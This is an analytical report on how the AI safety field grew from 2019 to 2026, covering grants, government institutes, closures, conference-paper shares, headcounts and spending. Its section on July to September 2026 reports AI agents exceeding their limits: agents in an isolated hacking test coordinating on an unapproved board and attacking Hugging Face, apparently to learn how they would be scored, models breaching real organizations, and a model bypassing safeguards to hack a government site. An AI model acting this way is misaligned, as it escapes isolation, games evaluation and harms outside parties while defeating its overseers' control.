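The July 2026 project found no grants specifically for testing models before 2024 and $96.7 million since, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Most of that money is the budgets of new government institutes. Australia promised A$29.9 million over four years, and its budget and Canada's together come to about $12 million a year. The British institute spends around £50 million a year, roughly five times as much. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced models.

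These institutes are mostly a delayed result of the events of 2023. Reasoning models gave them more to test but did not lead to their creation.

Britain's AI Security Institute also funds outside researchers. Its *Grants* page lists 20 projects on how AI failures could disrupt society, under a program first announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. A Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, with up to £200,000 for each project. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives its total as £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. The institute aims to shortlist an idea within two to four weeks, allows about two weeks for the full application and decides within another four. A researcher with an idea about agents could therefore have a decision in about ten weeks, which is fast for public money, and first results perhaps a year later.

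### Closures, new names and DeepSeek R1

Some safety work stopped in this period. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in April 2024. In May OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, whose leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left. The team had started in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Also in 2024, MIRI shifted from technical research to communication and policy.

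These events came before o1, so they can't be reactions to it. The July 2026 project counted eight closures or changes of direction between 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 31 foundings. The eight matter more than that ratio suggests, because the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI were the field's two oldest institutions and the Superalignment team had received one of the largest promises of computing power of any safety group.

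In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and later that year the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A count of organizations with "AI safety" in their names would fall after these changes even if no jobs had been cut. In Britain the work continued, and the Challenge Fund opened weeks after the renaming, but the emphasis moved toward cyberattacks. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network.

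DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, three weeks before governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, and 27 countries and the European Union had agreed to develop common thresholds for severe risks. The Paris discussions focused more on investment and deployment, but the timing alone doesn't show that DeepSeek's success caused the shift.

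But much of the turn was already under way. American voters had elected the new administration in November 2024, and in January it repealed President Biden's order on AI and issued one on removing barriers to American leadership. California's governor had vetoed a bill on AI safety tests and liability in September 2024. The French organizers had chosen the word "action" for the Paris summit before R1 existed. R1 probably strengthened the argument for competition, but it seems very unlikely that the summit would have resembled Bletchley without it.

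R1 was useful to researchers because it wrote out its reasoning in full, while OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning from users. R1 may therefore have made safety research easier while making governments less interested in safety. If so, the two effects could cancel out in a combined measure of the field.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

All the milestones so far were successes. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took serious actions that their developers had not asked for. Failures of this kind might persuade people who were unmoved by the successes, such as researchers who agreed that AI was improving but doubted that it would escape human control.

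The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 11–13 July by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website on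 health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The first people to respond already worked in the field. METR, OpenAI and Redwood Research each published an investigation on the same day, about six weeks after the attack. An organization founded because of the attack would barely have started operating by then.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match the commitment, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026). By 25 September OpenAI had also announced a pause in training its latest models until it had better safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest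 Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026). On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

There is much less to report about employees. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported that month. His resignation is a sign of alarm, but it doesn't show whether others moved into or out of safety work.

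On 12 October, British ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that officials were working out how to respond to incidents involving agents. They would also explore whether a bill on cyber security should cover the loss of control over AI, and how organizations could report near misses. The announcement consisted almost entirely of intentions and included no budget for this work.

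On 24 October, 100 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the government promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise the institute's budget of around £50 million a year by 80%. The Budget four days later included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*).

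techUK's *Budget Bytes*, by the British technology industry's trade association, counts more than £415 million for AI security. Most of this is for using AI against other dangers. A biosecurity initiative gets £165 million, largely to detect and counter disease threats, and two programs that use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and defend them get £130 million. Only the institute's £120 million, 29% of the total, is plainly for AI safety in the usual sense.

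The test by topic works on budgets too. The £40 million for a rogue-agent unit is very probably a response to that summer's incidents, because nobody would have created such a unit before they happened. The reason for the larger sum for the institute is less clear. The Straits Times connected it with the incidents, but techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in its Budget submission, and the government had been expanding the institute since 2023. HM Treasury presented the package partly as a condition for economic growth.

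In the same month Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, promised British safety researchers computing capacity worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The companies set the prices of their own services, so these sums aren't comparable with cash, and neither computing nor credits can pay researchers' salaries.

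The table separates what existed during the incidents from what companies and governments promised afterwards.

| | In place by July 2026 | Promised from September to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny of companies | METR, Redwood Research and the AI Security Institute | Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI; outside auditors under the White House accord |
| British public money | About £50 million a year for the institute | £120 million more for the institute; £40 million for a unit on rogue agents |
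| Computing | Whatever researchers could afford or borrow | $250 million from Nvidia over five years |
| Rules | Companies' own safety policies | Possible British rules on loss of control and near misses |

Of the commitments made after the incidents, only OpenAI's pause took effect immediately, and a pause doesn't add people to the field. If the usual delays apply, new grants and conference papers should appear in 2027, and new organizations in 2027 or 2028.

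Even then the effect will be hard to isolate. The estimate that donors would give about $1.8 billion in 2026 dates from around the time of the Hugging Face attack and is based on earlier figures from June. Donors had therefore planned to triple their giving before they knew about any of these incidents, and the numbers of staff and papers would probably rise sharply in 2027 even without them.

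## Did safety grow faster than AI itself?

The number of safety papers rises when the conferences grow, even if nobody becomes more interested in safety. That growth is not evidence of a special response to ChatGPT or any other milestone, because every subject with a steady share of the conferences grew at the same rate.

Even with a steady share, milestones could have helped safety grow. ChatGPT probably drew people into AI research of every kind, and a few of them would have ended up in safety. But a steady share would mean that milestones helped safety no more than they helped AI in general. A rising share means that safety grew faster than other subjects, but it doesn't show whether milestones, donors or teachers were the reason.

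### Larger conferences and a larger share

From 2019 to 2025, the number of safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 9 to 744, an 83-fold increase. This is the product of growth in the conferences and growth in safety's share of their papers. The total number of accepted papers rose from 2,701 to 12,249, about 4.5-fold, while the safety share rose from 0.33% to 6.07%, about 18-fold.

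If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025. If the share had risen but the conferences had not grown, they would have accepted about 164. They accepted 744, and most of the increase required both a larger share and larger conferences. Acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so easier reviewing doesn't explain the conferences' growth.

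The 18-fold figure depends heavily on the 9 papers of 2019. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became over different periods.

| Period | Accepted papers | Safety share | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 4.54 | 18.2 | 82.7 |
| 2020–2025 | 3.34 | 8.57 | 28.6 |
| 2020–2022 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.85 |
| 2022–2025 | 2.45 | 6.32 | 15.5 |

Safety's share of the conferences grew half as much when measured from 2020 instead of 2019, but safety still clearly grew faster than the conferences did. Between 2020 and 2022, the growth in safety came equally from larger conferences and from safety's larger share of them. Most of safety's gain relative to other subjects came after 2022.

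### Why another count gives 2%

ETO reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It found that safety research grew 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2% of AI research, because AI research was growing too. The previous edition, for 2017 to 2022, also gave 2%, so the two editions together could easily suggest that safety had grown only as fast as AI research.

But each 2% is a six-year average, and the two periods share five years, so the figure would hardly change even if the yearly share were rising. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research grew 121% from 2017 to 2022 while safety research grew 315%, so safety's share nearly doubled. ETO counted about 1.2 million AI articles in those years. If the annual number grew at a steady rate, it rose from roughly 130,000 in 2017 to 287,000 in 2022, and safety's share rose from about 1.4% to about 2.5%.

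ETO's figures therefore also show safety growing faster than AI, but by a much smaller margin than the conference figures do. The difference has three main causes.

ETO's 312% figure ends in 2023, when safety papers made up only 1.5% of papers at the conferences. Their share passed 4% in 2024. Before then, the conferences did not have an unusually high share of safety papers.

Another is ETO's definition of AI safety, which includes research on robustness, explainability and bias. These subjects already had many papers in 2017, and subjects that start large rarely grow 80-fold in six years. The definition also includes work on training the people who use AI and on systems that coordinate with humans, according to ETO's *How we define AI safety*.

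The third is ETO's denominator, which counts English-language AI articles in any journal or conference. About a third of the articles from 2017 to 2022 were on computer vision, and nearly 200,000 of those from 2019 to 2024 concerned medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. A hospital team training a program to read scans has little reason to write about the safety of language models. The three conferences publish much of the work on the methods behind chatbots, so safety researchers are more likely to publish there.

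Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* also cautions that the 2% figure misses safety work that never becomes a public paper. The conference figures miss this work too.

### The Almanac's figures to 2024

ETO's update extends the Almanac to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 American safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world's, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles. Safety's share would then be about 3%, compared with 1.9% at the three conferences over the same six years. ETO's share is expected to be higher because its definition of safety is broader.

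The rise from 2% to 3% is weak evidence of growth, because ETO seems to have changed how it counts. The previous edition attributed 30% of about 45,000 safety articles to American authors, or about 13,500. The new edition replaced 2018 with 2024, which should have raised that number because American output was growing, but it fell to 11,829. ETO says it has improved its data on authors' affiliations, which may explain the drop.

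Growth rates within the new edition avoid this problem. The table compares them for six countries, and its last column gives safety articles as a share of each country's AI articles.

| Country | Growth of AI research, 2019–2024 | Growth of safety research, 2019–2024 | Safety share of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 66% | 4.5% |
| United Kingdom | 48% | 119% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 43% | 139% | 3.9% |
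| Japan | 14% | 130% | 1.6% |
| China | 119% | 365% | 1.5% |
| India | 212% | 1,481% | 1.2% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all six countries, and also in Canada, France and Italy, the other countries for which ETO gives both figures. China and India produce about 35% of the world's AI articles, and a smaller share of their articles is about safety than in the other four. Their total output is also growing faster, which holds down safety's share of AI research worldwide even though that share is rising in both countries.

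Research on large language models grew 886% over the same years, to more than 130,000 articles. India is the only country in the table whose safety research grew faster than that. Safety research has outgrown AI research as a whole, but on ETO's definition it has probably grown more slowly than research on large language models, the systems that made safety prominent.

### AI ethics as a comparison

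At the ten conferences in Silva's study, the number of accepted papers rose 2.9-fold from 2020 to 2025. The number of AI ethics papers rose 3.8-fold, mostly because the conferences grew, since the ethics share of papers rose only 1.3-fold. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, and their share rose 13-fold.

In 2020 there were nine ethics papers for every safety paper. By 2025 safety was ahead, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Ethics kept its share partly because the three conferences devoted to it grew, from 138 accepted papers in 2020 to 459 in 2025. They published nearly a third of the ethics papers in 2025.

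Safety and ethics together rose from 5.1% to 12.4% of accepted papers, so most of safety's growth must have displaced subjects other than ethics. Some of the growth may reflect relabeling. Silva's rules count work on resisting attacks as safety if it studies language models but not if it studies image models, so a group could have raised the safety share just by switching from image models to language models.

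The relative number of safety and ethics papers also depends on how safety is defined. Silva counted almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years. Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly, found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 that mixed the two. Their collection did not yet include ICML or NeurIPS papers from 2025, so safety papers may now outnumber ethics papers.

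### People

Commentators often compare headcounts like the one in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* with the size of the AI workforce. Olson (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

It is hard to find a count of AI researchers in the same unit as the safety headcount, which is needed to calculate a ratio. Conference authors are one possible substitute. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors on 6,442 safety and ethics papers, or 3.2 per paper. If that ratio held for AI papers in general, the 12,249 papers accepted at the three main conferences in 2025 had roughly 39,000 authors, and the 600 technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount would equal about 1.5% of that number.

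That percentage is close to meaningless, because it divides full-time jobs by people who may have contributed to only one paper. Roytburg and Miller counted 9,634 authors whose papers in the collection were purely about safety, sixteen times the technical headcount. Their definition is broader and their count covers six years, but the gap mostly comes from who is counted as part of the field.

Growth rates are a fairer comparison. Technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, or grew 2.8-fold if the independent researchers in the 2022 estimate are left out. Accepted papers at the three conferences grew 2.45-fold. Technical safety staff therefore grew about as fast as AI research, while safety papers increased more than 15-fold. The number of AI researchers may have risen more slowly than the number of papers, in which case the safety workforce grew somewhat faster than the AI workforce.

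### Money

Comparisons of money give the largest ratios. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). The table compares this with estimates of private giving to AI safety.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
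|---|---|---|---|
| Private giving to AI safety | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion (expected) | 3.3-fold |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion | $725 billion (planned) | 1.8-fold |
| Capital spending for each dollar given | about $750 | about $400 | – |

Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, a website of charts about AI, puts spending on capabilities at 200 to 1,200 times spending on safety and notes that the ratio depends on how you count. Both ratios in the table fall within that range, but almost any other plausible way of counting would also give a ratio that does.

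These sums pay for different things. Capital spending goes to buildings, power equipment and chips that last for years, many of which serve search engines, online shops and business customers. Grants mostly pay researchers' salaries. The safety figure also leaves out government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which run some of their experiments in the same data centers. A ratio of 400 to 1 therefore doesn't mean that 400 people work on making AI more capable for each person who works on making it safe.

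The growth rates are more comparable than the amounts, provided that each series counts the same things in both years. By these estimates, donors' giving grew faster than the four companies' capital spending. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and donors' budgets can fall sharply, as Open Philanthropy's technical grants did after 2021.

Comparing investment with investment makes more sense. OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026). That is over a hundred times the $268 million that the July 2026 project recorded for all safety start-ups. Investors in both expect a return, so the gap reflects where they think the profits are. It is much weaker evidence of how many people work on safety.

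The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety would be a better measure still. OpenAI's promise of 20% to its Superalignment team was such a share, with the same unit on both sides of the ratio, but a promise doesn't show how much the team received.

### What the laboratories publish

Companies' own publications offer another like-for-like comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability accounted for 383 (15%) of the 2,540 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and 795 (12%) of the 6,899 papers from six American universities.

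These shares are several times higher than the conference or ETO figures, partly because the denominator includes only work on generative AI and partly because the definition includes problems with products in use. Strauss and colleagues also counted all the research that Anthropic and OpenAI published on their websites as work on generative AI.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a blog post from January 2026, estimated how the safety share of three companies' research had changed over time. It covered 59 publications from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. A language model rated how likely each was to be about safety based on its title, and a statistical model then estimated a trend for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, the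 company best known for its concern with safety.

Safety's share of Anthropic's publications can fall even when the number of safety publications rises, if the company publishes even more about its products. The blogger suggested that Anthropic's product teams might have become more vocal. Titles are also weak evidence of what publications are about. OpenAI's 59 posts in ten years average about six a year, so a few posts could change its trend.

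A laboratory's safety research can also serve its products. Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). Of these, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, which makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer. Only one was about building examples of misbehaving models, and none was mainly about controlling a model that might be working against its developers. They expected companies to have little commercial reason to take up some of the neglected topics. The share of a laboratory's research devoted to safety could therefore rise entirely because of work it needed to sell its chatbot.

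Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems such as bias in deployed products had declined, a shift that can't be seen in the total safety share.

None of these counts includes research that companies keep internal. Delaney and colleagues listed several reasons for not publishing safety research, including that it may help competitors or hostile governments and that writing a paper takes time. Strauss and colleagues said that companies were increasingly keeping their findings internal. If a company becomes more secretive about safety than about its other research, safety's share of its publications can fall even while its safety team grows.
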